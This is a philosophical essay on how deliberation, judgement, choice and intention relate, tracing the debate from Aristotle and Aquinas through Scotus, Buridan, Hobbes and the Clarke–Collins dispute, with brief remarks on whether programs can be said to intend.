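# Deliberation, Judgement and Action: How Intention Is Modelled in People and Machines

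## The question and its terms

Intention distinguishes doing something on purpose from merely having it happen, and planning to do something from expecting to do it. Philosophers have written about it since antiquity, mostly while asking how thinking about what to do leads to action. Psychologists now try to measure when it occurs, courts use it to grade offences, and computer scientists ask whether a program could have it. They all need an account of what happens in an agent between thinking and acting, but they do not agree on one.

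A simple example helps to define the terms. A traveller has an appointment across a river at nine o'clock, and she can take the bridge or the tunnel. The bridge is shorter but often has a queue, while the tunnel is longer but seldom jams. Over breakfast she compares the two, concludes that the tunnel is better, gets into her car and drives through it.

A driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel *wants* to be on time. She may also want the view from the bridge, or something she can't bring about, such as an empty road. She *deliberates* while she compares the routes, which takes time and could be cut short by a phone call. She *judges* when she concludes that the tunnel is best. She *chooses* when she settles on it, and she *intends* to take it for as long as she stays settled, which may be a few seconds, or a whole night if she decided the evening before. She *acts* when she drives.

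Several of these can clearly occur without the others. If someone cancels the appointment, she has formed an intention but never acted on it. If a lorry swerves and she brakes, she has acted without deliberating. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle counts acts on the spur of the moment as voluntary but not as chosen. But it is far from obvious that judging "the tunnel is best" and choosing the tunnel are two events, and much of the philosophy of action depends on whether they are.

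### Two questions that look like one

In the classical order of Aristotle and his medieval readers, one judgement comes before deliberation and another comes between deliberation and action. People sometimes say that deliberation comes between judgement and action, but this is true only of the first judgement.

Aristotle holds that we deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor takes it for granted that he should heal and deliberates about how. The traveller likewise starts from the judgement that she ought to be at her appointment and reasons backwards. To be there by nine she must be across the river by a quarter to, so she must take the tunnel, so she must turn left at the end of the road. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas describes the same process in his *Summa Theologiae* (New Advent's *Question 14. Counsel, which precedes choice*). The inquiry begins with what the agent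 intends in the future and stops at what the agent can do at once. In *Human Acts*, a later summary of his scheme, deliberation follows a judgement that the end should be attained and closes with a "last practical judgment" about the means.

So deliberation follows a judgement about the end and finishes in a judgement about the means. Choice comes between that second judgement and the action. One can therefore ask whether deliberation is a real stage at all, and whether anything comes after the judgement it reaches.

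An answer to either question leaves the other open. Aquinas thought that people often choose without deliberating. In his view, a writer doesn't deliberate about how to form his letters, because the rules of writing already determine that, and nobody deliberates about trifles. Where the matter is evident, a person judges at once. A commuter who takes the tunnel every day might judge this way. Even if we showed that she never compares the routes, we wouldn't know whether she still has to choose. Nor could we conclude, from another driver's hour of agonising, that his verdict needs some further power to carry it out.

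### Three answers

One tradition puts an act of will between judgement and action. In this faculty account, the intellect judges, and the *will* is the separate power that wants, intends and chooses. Aquinas writes in New Advent's *Question 13. Choice, which is an act of the will* that reason draws the practical conclusion and choice follows it; the intellect proposes an object to the will, and the will causes the outward action. The traveller who has concluded that the tunnel is best must still choose it before she turns the wheel. The contemporary philosopher R. Jay Wallace, quoted in *Receptivity and the Will* (2009), goes further, saying that people who have the power to choose in line with their conclusions about what they have reason to do can also use that power to choose against those conclusions. This easily makes sense of a traveller who thinks the tunnel best and takes the bridge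 for the view, but it is less clear what explains her choosing. If she chose for a reason, one would expect it to have figured in her deliberation already, and if she chose for none, the choice looks like an accident that happened to her.

On a rival view, the judgement is itself the choice. In *The Will as Reason*, Hieronymi defends the view that the will is practical reason itself, not an additional capacity that executes reason's judgements. When the traveller concludes "the tunnel, then", she has settled what to do, and only the driving remains. Donald Davidson held a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), he came to identify intending with an all-out, unconditional judgement that the action is desirable. Such views have trouble with the cases that a separate will helped to explain. Hieronymi grants that two kinds of case seem to show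 a gap between judgement and action: weakness of will, and ties, as when bridge and tunnel are equally good and the traveller drives off anyway. Kant's readers have met the same problem. He explicitly identified the will with practical reason, but Pendlebury reports that many interpreters conclude he cannot have meant it, since irrational and immoral action would then be impossible.

The remaining answer does not separate judging from a later stage of choosing. It uses a *policy*, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the agent may meet. In the usual notation, π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and the probabilities for each situation add up to 1. The traveller's policy might be to take the tunnel with probability 1 when the radio reports a queue on the bridge, and with probability 0.1 when it reports none. An agent may compute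 its policy from beliefs and values, typically by picking the action with the highest expected utility (the average worth of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), or may learn it by trial and error.

In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes rejected the idea of the will as a separate power but kept deliberation as a process. In the chapter of *Leviathan* that appears online as Standard Ebooks' *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions*, he treats deliberation as an alternation of appetites and aversions, and the will as the last of them before the action, "the act, not the faculty, of willing". He adds that beasts deliberate too, and so must have will.

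A policy by itself doesn't specify what goes on inside the agent. Even if a will moves the traveller across the river every morning for a year, her crossings still fit some policy. The policy account therefore conflicts with the other two only if it also claims that nothing needs explaining beyond how beliefs and values lead to action.

### The three guises of intention

The word "intention" is also difficult. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which founded the contemporary philosophy of action according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (1998), introduces the subject under three heads. The first is *intention for the future*. The evening before her trip, the traveller intends to take the tunnel, and she can intend this before she has done anything about it. The second is the *intention with which* she acts. On the road, she turns left with the intention of reaching the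 tunnel, and heads for the tunnel with the intention of being on time. The third is acting *intentionally*. She drives into the tunnel intentionally, which would not be true if she had entered it because she misread a sign.

For Anscombe, an action is intentional when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. The question applies if the person answers "To be on time" or even "For no particular reason", but not if she answers "I did not know I was doing that". A person can know what she is doing under one description but not under another, so the same act may be intentional under only some of its descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002) retells Davidson's example of someone who flips a switch, lights up a room and so alerts a burglar. On Davidson's view, which Anscombe shared, this is one act, intentional under the description "lighting up the room"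 but not under "alerting the burglar".

Anscombe treats the future tense similarly. "I am going to be late" and "I am going to take the tunnel" have the same grammar, but a traveller would support the first with evidence about traffic and the second with a reason for taking the tunnel. This contrast assumes that we can already tell reasons for acting from reasons for believing. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* points out that Anscombe takes up that distinction only when she comes to intentional action.

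What do the three guises have in common? Davidson first thought that stating the intention with which someone acts only redescribes the action in terms of a desire and a belief. For example, someone takes a turning because she wants to be on time and believes it will get her there. This theory could not explain intention for the future, because a man may intend to write a book review before he has even opened the book, and then there is no action to redescribe. Most philosophers since have taken intention to be a state of mind and have tried to explain the other two guises in terms of it. They must then explain how the state must cause an act for the act to be intentional. Suppose a man intends to shake as a signal to his confederate, and the intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. His intention caused the shaking, but he did not shake intentionally.

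A minority who follow Anscombe explain intention in terms of action, rather than the reverse. For Michael Thompson, to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it, so a traveller who intends to cross a river is, in a thin sense, already crossing it while asleep in bed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists awkward cases for this theory too. Someone who plans to blink at three o'clock tomorrow need not take any steps beforehand. Someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turning can no longer do what she intends, and it is odd to say she is in the middle of doing it.

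This dispute bears on the act of will. Anscombe argues that when we call an action intentional, we do not mention any extra feature it has at the time, and that it is a mistake to identify the "real" intention with an inner event that sets the body moving. If she is right, we will not find the traveller's intention in a moment of willing between her verdict and her hand on the wheel.

### Intended results and foreseen side effects

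The traveller knows that her car will lengthen the queue in the tunnel and delay the driver behind her, but she does not take the tunnel in order to delay him. The delay is a *foreseen side effect*, a result that she expects but does not act in order to bring about. A second traveller, bound for the same appointment, takes the same tunnel in order to delay a rival in the car behind. He foresees the same delay as she does, but he intends it because it is a means to his end.

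Anscombe's test is that a person cannot do one thing to bring about another while accepting that the second will not happen. If both travellers are assured that the driver behind will lose no time, the schemer loses his reason for taking the tunnel, while the other traveller drives on as before.

In Anscombe's own example, a man moves his arm up and down, and by doing so works a pump, refills a house's water supply and poisons the people inside, because the water is contaminated. If he means to kill them, these descriptions form a series in which each gives the intention of the one before, and the last gives the intention of them all. But suppose he knows about the poison and says that he didn't care about it, since he was only doing his job. Anscombe holds that this reply is not among the answers that mark an action as intentional. Michael Bratman, whose theory treats intentions as plans,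 and Gilbert Harman both allow that people can do intentionally what they merely foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly says of a similar case that the hired pumper poisons the household intentionally, though he did not intend the harm. The two sides disagree about whether to call the poisoning intentional, but if the man is telling the truth, neither counts the deaths among his aims.

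He may not be telling the truth, since a paid assassin could say the same words. Anscombe then asks whether a man can determine his intentions just by saying what they are. She had already observed that a plain description of what someone is doing very often also correctly describes what he intends.

### Blame and machines

Blame depends on these distinctions. Aristotle grants pardon, and sometimes pity, for involuntary acts, including those that someone is physically forced into and those that someone does in ignorance of the particular circumstances and later regrets. So the pumper who has never heard of the poison, and is horrified to learn of it, is judged differently from the one who knew. The doctrine of double effect goes further, holding that it is sometimes permissible to cause as a side effect a harm that would be wrong to cause as a means. The three answers also put the fault in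 different places. If choice is a separate act of will, a person may judge well and choose badly, and we can blame the choice without faulting the judgement. If judgement already is choice, the fault has to lie in how the person settled the question. The abstract of *The will as reason* (2009) argues for this view on the grounds that people are answerable for what they will in a very particular way, which is easiest to understand if willing consists in settling a question. In a policy account, we can criticise only the beliefs and values behind the action, or the process that produced the policy.

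The answers diverge further for machines. Suppose that the traveller's navigation program picks the tunnel. Aquinas held that devices such as clocks and engines choose nothing. They move in an orderly way because their makers' reason has arranged them, much as an arrow flies straight because of the archer. Someone who thinks that judgement is choice would ask whether the program settles a question for reasons of its own. The policy account has no initial barrier to attributing intention to the program, because the program has a policy in the same sense as the driver does. But the account needs a way to distinguish policies that involve intention from those that don't, if it is to exclude thermostats.

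Some behaviour falls between intentional action and mere mechanism. Harry Frankfurt's example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a spider crossing a table. The spider controls its legs and moves them for a purpose, but its activity is of a lower level than the intentional action of a person who has weighed her options and adopted a goal. A program's behaviour might also belong in this middle category. A language model complicates the comparison because, unlike the spider, it can print a sentence announcing that it will take the tunnel and giving a reason, although Anscombe's doubt about the man at the pump applies to that sentence too.

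## How judgement moves the will in Aristotle and Aquinas

Aquinas built his account of the will on Aristotle's account of choice, which needs only reasoning and desire. The traveller's judgement that the tunnel is best is a piece of reasoning, and her wanting to be on time is a desire. Aristotle has to explain how the two combine to move her to act, and whether her choice is anything more than that combination.

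### Aristotle on choice

In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle works towards a definition of choice by distinguishing it from things that people confuse with it. Choice is not appetite or anger, because animals have both and do not choose. It is not wish, because people can wish for the impossible, such as never dying, or for something they cannot influence, such as an athlete's victory, but they choose only what they think they can bring about themselves. It is not opinion, because opinions are true or false while choices are good or bad, and because some people hold fairly sound opinions but choose badly out of vice. Aristotle allows that an opinion may come before a choice or accompany it. He argues only that the two are different, so one could still reply that choice is a special, practical kind of judgement.

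Aristotle says that people deliberate about things that are up to them and that do not always turn out the same way. Navigators deliberate more than gymnasts because their art is less exact. If several means would achieve an end, people ask which is easiest and best. If only one would, they work back from it to a first step, as the traveller did from her appointment. Aristotle compares this to analysing a figure in geometry, where the last step in the analysis is the first in the construction. The search fails if a step is impossible, for example because it needs money that nobody will lend. Deliberation also stops at what people can perceive. They can see whether something is bread and whether the baker has baked it properly, and if they deliberated about such things too, they would never finish.

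For Aristotle, a person stops inquiring how to act when he has traced the action back to himself, specifically to the "ruling part" of himself, which chooses. Aristotle compares this part to Homer's kings, who announced their choices to the people. The person therefore chooses the same thing he was deliberating about, once it is settled, and so Aristotle defines choice as "deliberate desire of things in our own power".

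In Book VI, Aristotle explains how the two halves of that definition fit together. Pursuit and avoidance are to desire what affirmation and denial are to thought. In a good choice, the reasoning is true, the desire is right, and the desire pursues exactly what the reasoning asserts. *Practical Truth* (2016) points out that Aristotle is writing here about adult humans who have language, and about action and decision in a sense that excludes children and beasts. Aristotle says that thought moves nothing unless it is directed at an end. Choice causes the action, and desire together with reasoning about an end causes the choice. He allows choice to be called either "desiderative reason or ratiocinative desire".

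On this account, the traveller's verdict can move her because she wanted to be on time before she started thinking about routes. Her reasoning connects the tunnel with that desire, so she comes to want to take the tunnel. Aristotle does not add a separate power that turns the verdict into a desire.

### The practical syllogism

In *On the Motion of Animals*, Aristotle asks why thinking sometimes leads to movement and sometimes does not. He answers by comparing theoretical reasoning with what later readers named the practical syllogism. Someone who puts two theoretical premises together grasps the conclusion at once, whereas practical premises result in "a conclusion which is an action". One practical premise concerns what is good and the other what is possible. For example, a man needs a covering, and a coat is a covering, so he needs a coat. He ought to make what he needs, so he makes a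 coat, beginning with whatever he has to do first. Book VII of the *Ethics* has a shorter example: if everything sweet must be tasted and this thing is sweet, a person who is able and unhindered must taste it at once.

Philosophers still argue about whether the conclusion of a practical syllogism can be an action. Aristotle says so three times within a few lines, but one of the conclusions he calls an action is "I must make a coat", which looks more like a thought. *Is There Anything Logically Distinctive About Practical Syllogisms?* allows the conclusion to be either an action or a proposition that one should do something, followed immediately by action. It also notes that the evidence is limited, since Aristotle discusses the subject only in short passages of three works.

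The literal reading, on which the conclusion is an action, clearly distinguishes practical from theoretical reasoning. A man who worked out that he needed a coat and then sat still would seem only to have formed an opinion about coats. But Aristotle adds that the action follows only if nothing prevents it. If the traveller settles on the tunnel and then finds that her car won't start, she has surely finished her reasoning, although she has not driven anywhere.

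*The Conclusion of Practical Reason* raises a more technical difficulty for the view that practical reasoning concludes in an action. Someone wants to read in the bedroom, believes that she must turn on the light to do so, and reasons well in turning it on. Suppose that, as in Davidson's example, she thereby alerts a burglar. If turning on the light and alerting the burglar are one action, either description should serve equally well as the conclusion, yet nothing in her premises supports alerting a burglar. A defender can reply that the conclusion is the action under the description that the premises supply. But a description is something the agent has in mind, so the reply reintroduces a thought in addition to the movement.

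Price (2016), in *Choice and Action in Aristotle*, argues that the object of choice is an act, not a proposition. A traveller, for example, chooses *to take* a tunnel, not *that she takes* it. If so, what she chooses and what she then does are the same thing, whether or not the act is part of her reasoning.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025) rejects the assumption behind much of this dispute, that the syllogism is a model of deliberation. Aristotle's treatise is about how the soul moves the body in every animal that can move itself, including insects. On the encyclopedia's reading, the syllogism is an analogy for what triggers movement. An animal that desires drink and perceives some drinks immediately, just as a thinker who has both premises immediately draws the conclusion. The perception activates the desire, which consists partly in a heating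 or chilling around the heart. This change of temperature makes a gas there expand or contract, which moves the limbs. Aristotle compares the process to automatic puppets, in which a tiny movement releases the levers. People may need to deliberate to find the object of their desire, but the trigger is the same.

Other scholars, including Martha Nussbaum, read the passage differently, and the coat-maker who reasons back to his first step does seem to be deliberating. Still, the encyclopedia's reading removes a real conflict. In the *Ethics*, deliberation ends in choice, which then causes the action, so deliberation cannot also end in the action itself. If the syllogism describes the trigger and not the deliberation, Aristotle can hold both that deliberation ends in choice and that the syllogism ends in action. The syllogism then resembles a policy, since it gives a movement for each combination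 of desire and perception, while choice belongs only to creatures that can deliberate.

### Aquinas's sequence of acts

Aquinas accepts that choice combines reasoning with desire, but he assigns them to two powers, reasoning to the intellect (which he also calls reason) and desire to the will. In the *Summa Theologiae* (*Summa Th. I-II EN Qu.15 a.3*), he summarises the order of action as apprehension of the end, then desire for the end, then counsel about the means, then desire for the means. Questions 8 to 17 divide these steps further.

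| Act | Power | What it acts on | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprehension | Intellect | An end, seen as good | Something to want |
| Wish | Will | The end, simply as desirable | A want with no means attached |
| Intention | Will | The end, as something to reach by some means | A reason to look for means |
| Counsel | Intellect | Possible means | One or more that would work |
| Consent | Will | Each means that counsel approves | A set of acceptable means |
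| Judgement | Intellect | The acceptable means, compared | A verdict on which is best |
| Choice | Will | One means, in preference to others | A settled option |
| Command | Intellect, moved by the will | The powers that must carry it out | An order to act |
| Use | Will | Those same powers, and through them limbs and tools | The outward act |
| Enjoyment | Will | The end, once reached | Nothing further; the will rests |

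On the morning of her appointment, the traveller thinks of being there at nine as good, and so she wishes for it. She might get no further. Bowlin (1998), in *Psychology and Theodicy in Aquinas*, uses health to explain the difference between wishing and intending. Healthy people find health desirable but are usually not doing anything about it, and someone who does not know how to secure his health may only wish for it. The traveller intends to be at her appointment once she sets herself to get there, even before she knows how.

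Through counsel, she finds that the bridge and the tunnel would both get her there, and she consents to both. A person can consent to several incompatible means, because consenting to a means is only finding it acceptable. She then uses reason to compare the two routes and judges the tunnel better. Choosing the tunnel adds a preference for one means over another, which consent lacks.

She has now chosen, but she is still at the breakfast table. Aquinas assigns the command to act to reason rather than to the will, because commanding is a way of telling someone something. Reason can express this as a statement, "This is what you should do", which moves nobody, or as an order, "Do this", which does move her, but only because the force of her earlier act of will carries over into it. Aquinas draws this distinction in reply to the objection that a man who judges that he should do something does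 not do it at once. So even after choice, he distinguishes knowing what to do from starting to do it.

She then leaves the house and drives to work, which involves what Aquinas calls use. Her will applies her eyes to the road and her hands to the wheel, and through her hands it applies the car, as a rider uses a horse. Aquinas attributes an action like this to the will rather than the hands, just as people attribute a house to the builder rather than his tools. When she is in her chair at nine, her will rests in the end it has reached, which Aquinas calls enjoyment. He thinks animals are capable of enjoyment but not use, because they move their limbs by instinct, without knowing how the limbs serve the purpose.

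### How intellect and will move each other

The traveller's intellect moves her will at several points in this sequence, and her will also moves her intellect, since she looks for routes because she wants to arrive. Aquinas explains this two-way influence by distinguishing what a person wills from whether she wills anything at a given moment. The intellect determines what she wills by presenting an object to the will, which Aquinas calls the *specification* of the act. The will controls whether the act takes place, which he calls its *exercise*.

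In *On Evil*, Aquinas gives the example of a man who, because he wills to be healthy, deliberates about how to achieve this and then wills to take medicine. His will has moved itself, in the sense that by willing the end it brought itself to will a means. Bowlin, setting out the reading on which the intellect is in charge, says that this concedes very little to the will. Wanting health makes it possible for the man to choose medicine, but his intellect still works out that he should take it. Wang (2008), in *The Indetermination of Reason and the Role of the Will*, reads the same text more strongly, taking self-movement to mean that the will's inclination to one reasonable plan has no cause beyond the person's own freedom.

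Aquinas also says that no object can force the will to act, because a person can always stop thinking about the object. This holds even for happiness, the only object the will cannot reject if it wills anything at all. The will withholds its act by directing the intellect's attention elsewhere. The traveller can't make a missed appointment look good merely by wanting it to, but she can turn up the radio and stop thinking about the time.

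Anything short of complete happiness lacks some good, so the intellect can focus on what is good about it or on what it lacks. A trip through a tunnel is quick, but it is also dark and has no view, so going can look good and so can staying at home. Aquinas traces this freedom to judge either way to the generality of thought. An architect who has in mind only the idea of a house can build a square one or a round one, because the idea does not determine the shape.

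### How many steps, and in what order

Later followers of Aquinas arranged his acts in a list of twelve, pairing acts of the intellect with acts of the will. Modern summaries vary. Aquinas Online's *The Nature of Voluntary Action* lists ten, and it uses "counsel" for the comparison that comes after consent, whereas Aquinas uses the word for the search that comes before. Kevin Flannery, whom Wang quotes, objects to the pairing because, if counsel goes with consent and judgement with choice, the will seems only to supply the force to carry out what the intellect has already decided. Flannery prefers the order counsel, judgement, consent, choice, in which the agent still has options when choosing.

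Westberg (1994), in *Right Practical Reason*, reduces the scheme to four stages: intention, deliberation, decision and execution. He argues that Aquinas was much closer to Aristotle than people often recognise, and that intellect and will work together within each stage. His main evidence about choice is Aquinas's remark that it is materially an act of the will but formally an act of reason. On Westberg's reading, the will's approval and reason's verdict form a single choice, as bronze and shape form a single statue, so the approval is not added later. The practical syllogism is itself the choice, and its conclusion is both a judgement that one should do something and a desire to do it, which brings Aquinas close to the view that judging is already choosing.

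Bowlin objects that Westberg goes too far in merging wish with intention. In neighbouring passages, Aquinas says that people want things such as life and knowledge by natural necessity, but also that nothing moves the will to them by necessity. He would be contradicting himself unless wanting and intending were different acts. People cannot help wanting knowledge in general, but on a particular day they may intend something that interferes with gaining it. This is a good reason to distinguish wish from intention, though it does not affect Westberg's account of choice.

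*Moral Theory*, a set of course notes on Aquinas, explains that he orders ends and means in two opposite ways. The end comes first in the order of intention and last in the order of execution. For example, someone who decides to take a holiday begins with the thought of the holiday and reasons back to phoning his father to ask him to pay for it. He then acts in the reverse order, starting with the call and finishing with the holiday.

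Some of the acts clearly happen at different times. The man in *On Evil* wills health before he has found the medicine. A traveller who settles on the tunnel in the evening does not start driving until morning, so her choice and her use of her limbs are hours apart. Other acts need not be separate events. If counsel approves only one means, according to *Summa Th. I-II EN Qu.15 a.3*, consent and choice are a single act under two names. It is called consent because the person approves of the means, and choice because he prefers it to the ones he did not approve. The same passage on use allows the acts to nest inside one another, so the will can consent to choose and even consent to consent. It is safest to read the list as an order of dependence, parts of which are sometimes spread out in time.

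Suppose the police have closed the bridge, so the traveller can only take the tunnel. She sees this at once and skips counsel. Bowlin cites a similar example from Aquinas, in which someone who wills to cross the sea must also want a ship. Yet Aquinas also says that there is no choice where things are altogether determined to one outcome. The two claims are compatible if a traveller with a single route still has an alternative. She can stay at home, because reason can also see not acting as good. She has nothing left to choose only if she holds her intention to arrive fixed, and in that case no separate act of will is needed between seeing the route and taking it.

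### Whether the last judgement settles the choice

The case is harder when both routes are open and reason prefers the tunnel. On the intellectualist reading, which Bowlin associates with J. B. Korolec and Alan Donagan, this preference determines the choice. Bowlin gives the example of a passenger who intends to cross the sea safely and has three ships to choose from. If all three are equally seaworthy, he picks one arbitrarily. If he judges one best, all things considered, he necessarily chooses it, given his intention. The argument for this reading is that acts of will must be intelligible. People explain a choice by saying what the person saw in the thing chosen, and a will that moved without any such judgement would move at random.

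Critics have long replied that such a will is not free. In 1277 the Bishop of Paris condemned many propositions, including the claim that the will cannot abstain from what reason prescribes. Duns Scotus later made the will itself the cause of its own acts. Some twentieth-century readers, including Bernard Lonergan, found a self-moving will in Aquinas too. *Freedom in Aquinas* (Robidoux, 2021) quotes Lonergan's list of four things that Aquinas presupposes in a free act. More than one course of action must be possible, the intellect must be able to work out more than one, the first that occurs to it must not automatically determine the will, and the will must move itself. Lonergan adds the fourth because the other three leave the outcome open without specifying what decides it.

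Wang tries to avoid both extremes. In his view, practical reasoning usually supports several conclusions, and the will accepts one of them. He relies on a passage in *On Truth* where Aquinas writes that the will "does not of necessity follow reason" and that a person may not yet have accepted the option that reason ranks higher. Wang concludes that the will can take a lower-ranked option, as long as reason has found something good in it. A diner who picks Italian food over equally good Mexican food acts for a reason, since Italian food is good, but that reason doesn't explain why he picked it over Mexican. Wang accepts this and calls the movement of the will "a kind of unanalysable fact". Intellectualists can reasonably object that he needed the will to explain why a person chooses one option over another, and he leaves that unexplained.

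Westberg's four stages do not settle the argument either. Bowlin points out that if the intellect determines what the will wants, a critic who wants the will to be free has no reason to care whether the two powers act in turn or together. He concludes that Aquinas never had a single theory. Aquinas uses the intellectualist psychology he took from Aristotle to explain ordinary human action, but he turns to Augustine, who gives the will more independence, to explain Adam's fall.

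Suppose the traveller judges the tunnel best but takes the bridge for the view. Donagan, as Wang quotes him, holds that even when the will seems to defy the intellect, some judgement directs it, however foolish or vicious. If so, she must have come to favour the bridge by the time she turned towards it, whereas Wang's account allows that she may still have ranked the tunnel first when her will settled on the bridge. Both agree that she saw something good in the bridge, so her explanation that she wanted the view fits either account.

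## Whether a person can choose against their own judgement

Judging and choosing must be different things if the traveller can freely turn towards the bridge while still thinking the tunnel best, or if she can choose when her judgement has ranked neither route first. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denied the first possibility, claiming that nobody who knows or believes that a better course is open to him will carry on with a worse one. What he denied is called in Greek *akrasia*, acting intentionally against one's own judgement of what is best, and English-speaking philosophers usually call it weakness of will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) shows what is odd about it with everyday choices. Nobody is puzzled when a woman picks a holiday in Paris although she knows that Peoria is cheaper, or when a man picks chocolate mousse although he knows that dry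 cereal is healthier, because each may well think the chosen option better overall. But if a man picks one option while convinced that another is better overall, we start to doubt that he really is convinced.

### A will that can hold back

John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan who taught at Oxford and Paris around 1300, gave the will more independence than Aquinas did. He held that the intellect is a natural power, which cannot help assenting to a proof it understands. The will is a different kind of power, because in exactly the same circumstances it can want what the intellect presents, reject it, or do neither. Aquinas thought a person could resist an attractive object by thinking about something else, but Scotus thought she could hold back even while still thinking about the object. Like Aquinas, he made a partial exception for happiness, which the will can decline to want but cannot reject.

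Scotus appeals partly to experience. Someone who wills a thing experiences herself as able to refuse it or hold back. A critic can answer that a person who did not know what was moving her would have the same experience. Scotus's argument from blame is stronger. Following Anselm, he distinguishes an inclination to one's own advantage from an inclination to justice, and imagines an angel that has only the first. The angel would pursue whatever its intellect showed to be advantageous, as hard as it could, and nobody could blame it, because it could not restrain itself. We do blame people for greed, so they must be able to restrain themselves. This seems right, but it requires only that people respond to justice as well as to advantage. It is less clear that their will must also be able to go against what their intellect concludes after considering both.

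Scotus holds that nothing beyond the will itself causes it to choose one way rather than the other, because determining itself is simply what a will does. Wang's "unanalysable fact" derives from this view and has the same weakness.

### When judgement finds no winner

John Buridan, a fourteenth-century philosopher in Paris, held that the will cannot choose what the intellect judges to be the lesser good, but that it can postpone choosing so that the intellect can reconsider. In the example known as Buridan's ass, a hungry ass stands midway between two equally good piles of hay. It has no reason to prefer either, so it keeps postponing the choice until it starves. The example does not appear in Buridan's surviving works and probably began as a joke at his expense.

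Aquinas had already considered a version of the problem, in which a man is equally far from two equally appetising foods. He replied that the man can always consider some respect in which one is better. Leibniz later denied that a perfect tie could occur, since no line through the middle of the ass would divide the universe into two matching halves. Neither reply fits ordinary experience very well. A shopper who wants a tin of tomatoes takes one from a row of twenty without looking for a respect in which it is better than the others, and a tiny difference that she doesn't notice can't be her reason for taking it. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser call this *picking* in *Picking and Choosing* (1977).

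People do pick between options they judge equally good, so action does not require a judgement that one option is better than the rest. This does not show that they have a will in Scotus's sense. Choosing each pile of hay with probability one half would also keep the ass from starving, and a coin toss is nothing like a rational power. Ties therefore show that something has to settle the choice when neither option is judged better, but a very simple mechanism could do this. Akrasia is a more demanding test, because the person judges one option better and still chooses another.

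### Hobbes's last appetite

Hobbes takes the will to be the last appetite before the action, and in the *Leviathan* chapter from Standard Ebooks he explains why earlier appetites don't count. When people say that a man once had a will to do something but refrained, Hobbes calls this a mere inclination, because if an earlier appetite were enough to make an action voluntary, an earlier aversion would be enough to make it involuntary, and the same action would be both. He also links the word "deliberation" with losing a liberty, since deliberation ends when the traveller acts or finds that she can't, and she is then no longer free to take either route.

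Hobbes's account allows for a decision made in advance. According to lecture slides from the University of Western Ontario, he treats an intention as the last desire to emerge when something such as sleep interrupts deliberation. The person does not act on it yet, but we assume that they will when their attention returns to the project.

Hobbes rejects the scholastic definition of the will as "rational appetite". He argues that voluntary acts proceed from the will, so if the will were a rational appetite, no voluntary act could be against reason. But people do act voluntarily against reason, so he instead defines the will as "an appetite resulting from a precedent deliberation".

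The argument depends on what "rational" means. If a rational appetite always follows reason's judgement, Hobbes is right, and his argument counts against anyone who thinks that the intellect's last judgement fixes the choice. But for Aquinas, an appetite is rational when it gets its objects from the intellect. The intellect can present the view from the bridge as pleasant and still rank the bridge second. A person who then chooses the bridge for its view acts against reason's judgement, but the will still got its object from the intellect.

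John Bramhall, the Bishop of Derry, had defended a will of this kind against Hobbes several years before *Leviathan* appeared. According to Russell's *The Free Will Problem*, Bramhall held that the will consults the understanding about how to achieve an end. The understanding proposes an object to the will without forcing it, and so determines the will "not naturally but morally", in Bramhall's phrase. One can use this to answer the argument in *Leviathan* by saying that an appetite that takes counsel from reason is rational even when it ignores the counsel. Bramhall needed it to be possible to ignore the counsel, because he thought that the essence of sin is to commit what one might have avoided. He also held that children and madmen act voluntarily, but that only someone who deliberates and makes a rational choice acts freely.

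Hobbes said that he did not know what moral efficacy was. In *Of Liberty and Necessity*, reprinted in *The English works of Thomas Hobbes of Malmesbury, Volume 04*, he argues that the last dictate of the judgement completes a set of causes that together make the action necessary, as the last feather may break the back of a horse that is already almost overloaded. He thought that every event either has a sufficient cause or happens by chance. He also thought it absurd to say that the will determines itself, since it is the man who wills, just as it is the man who dances and not his ability to dance. Bramhall answered that the power to will comes from God and each act of willing comes from that power, so nothing begins from itself. This avoids the absurdity but does not explain why the power produced one act rather than the other.

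Hobbes supports his claim that animals deliberate by describing a horse that shies at a strange shape, then goes forward again to avoid the spur, much as a man hesitates between hope and fear. He counts even habitual acts such as walking as voluntary, because the person once had to consider how to place his feet.

Bramhall objected that if the outcome is already fixed, asking for advice is pointless. Pomona College's *Bramhall and Hobbes on Free Will* (2025) lists this among his main objections. Hobbes had a good answer, which was that consultation is one of the causes of the choice and so is no more pointless than any other cause. Someone who says "if I am to choose this, I shall choose it whether or not I think about it" might as well say that if he is to live until tomorrow, he will live even if he stabs himself with a sword today.

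Hobbes can easily describe the traveller who takes the bridge as acting against her earlier judgement. She compared the routes at breakfast and favoured the tunnel, but at the turning she pictured the river, and that thought came last. It is much harder for him to say that she acts against a judgement she still holds. According to Hobbes, a person uses "good" to mean whatever he desires, so if she now wants the bridge most, she also now calls it good. Hobbes criticised his opponents for ruling out voluntary acts against reason, but on his own theory most of these acts are changes of mind.

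### Clarke and Collins on the last judgement

The dispute resumed in 1717, when Anthony Collins, a friend of John Locke, published *A Philosophical Inquiry Concerning Human Liberty* and the clergyman Samuel Clarke published *Remarks* on it. Collins argued that people always will what seems best to them at the time. They do not control how things seem, just as they do not control what they see when they open their eyes, so he concluded that they do not control what they will. He denied that choices between equally good options were an exception. If a man takes one of two similar eggs, causes such as his habits and the way he is standing have led him to that egg.

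Clarke agreed that judging is passive and used this against Collins. He argued that to act is to exert oneself, and that something passive cannot be the efficient cause of an exertion. If Collins means that the last judgement *is* the start of the exertion, he has given two things one name, and if he means that they are distinct, he has not shown that one must produce the other. In an earlier work, Clarke gave the example of a man in good health and sound mind who judges it unreasonable to kill himself and is not tempted to. The man will certainly not do it, but he has the physical power to, so Clarke concluded that the "moral necessity" of his acting as he judges is not really necessity.

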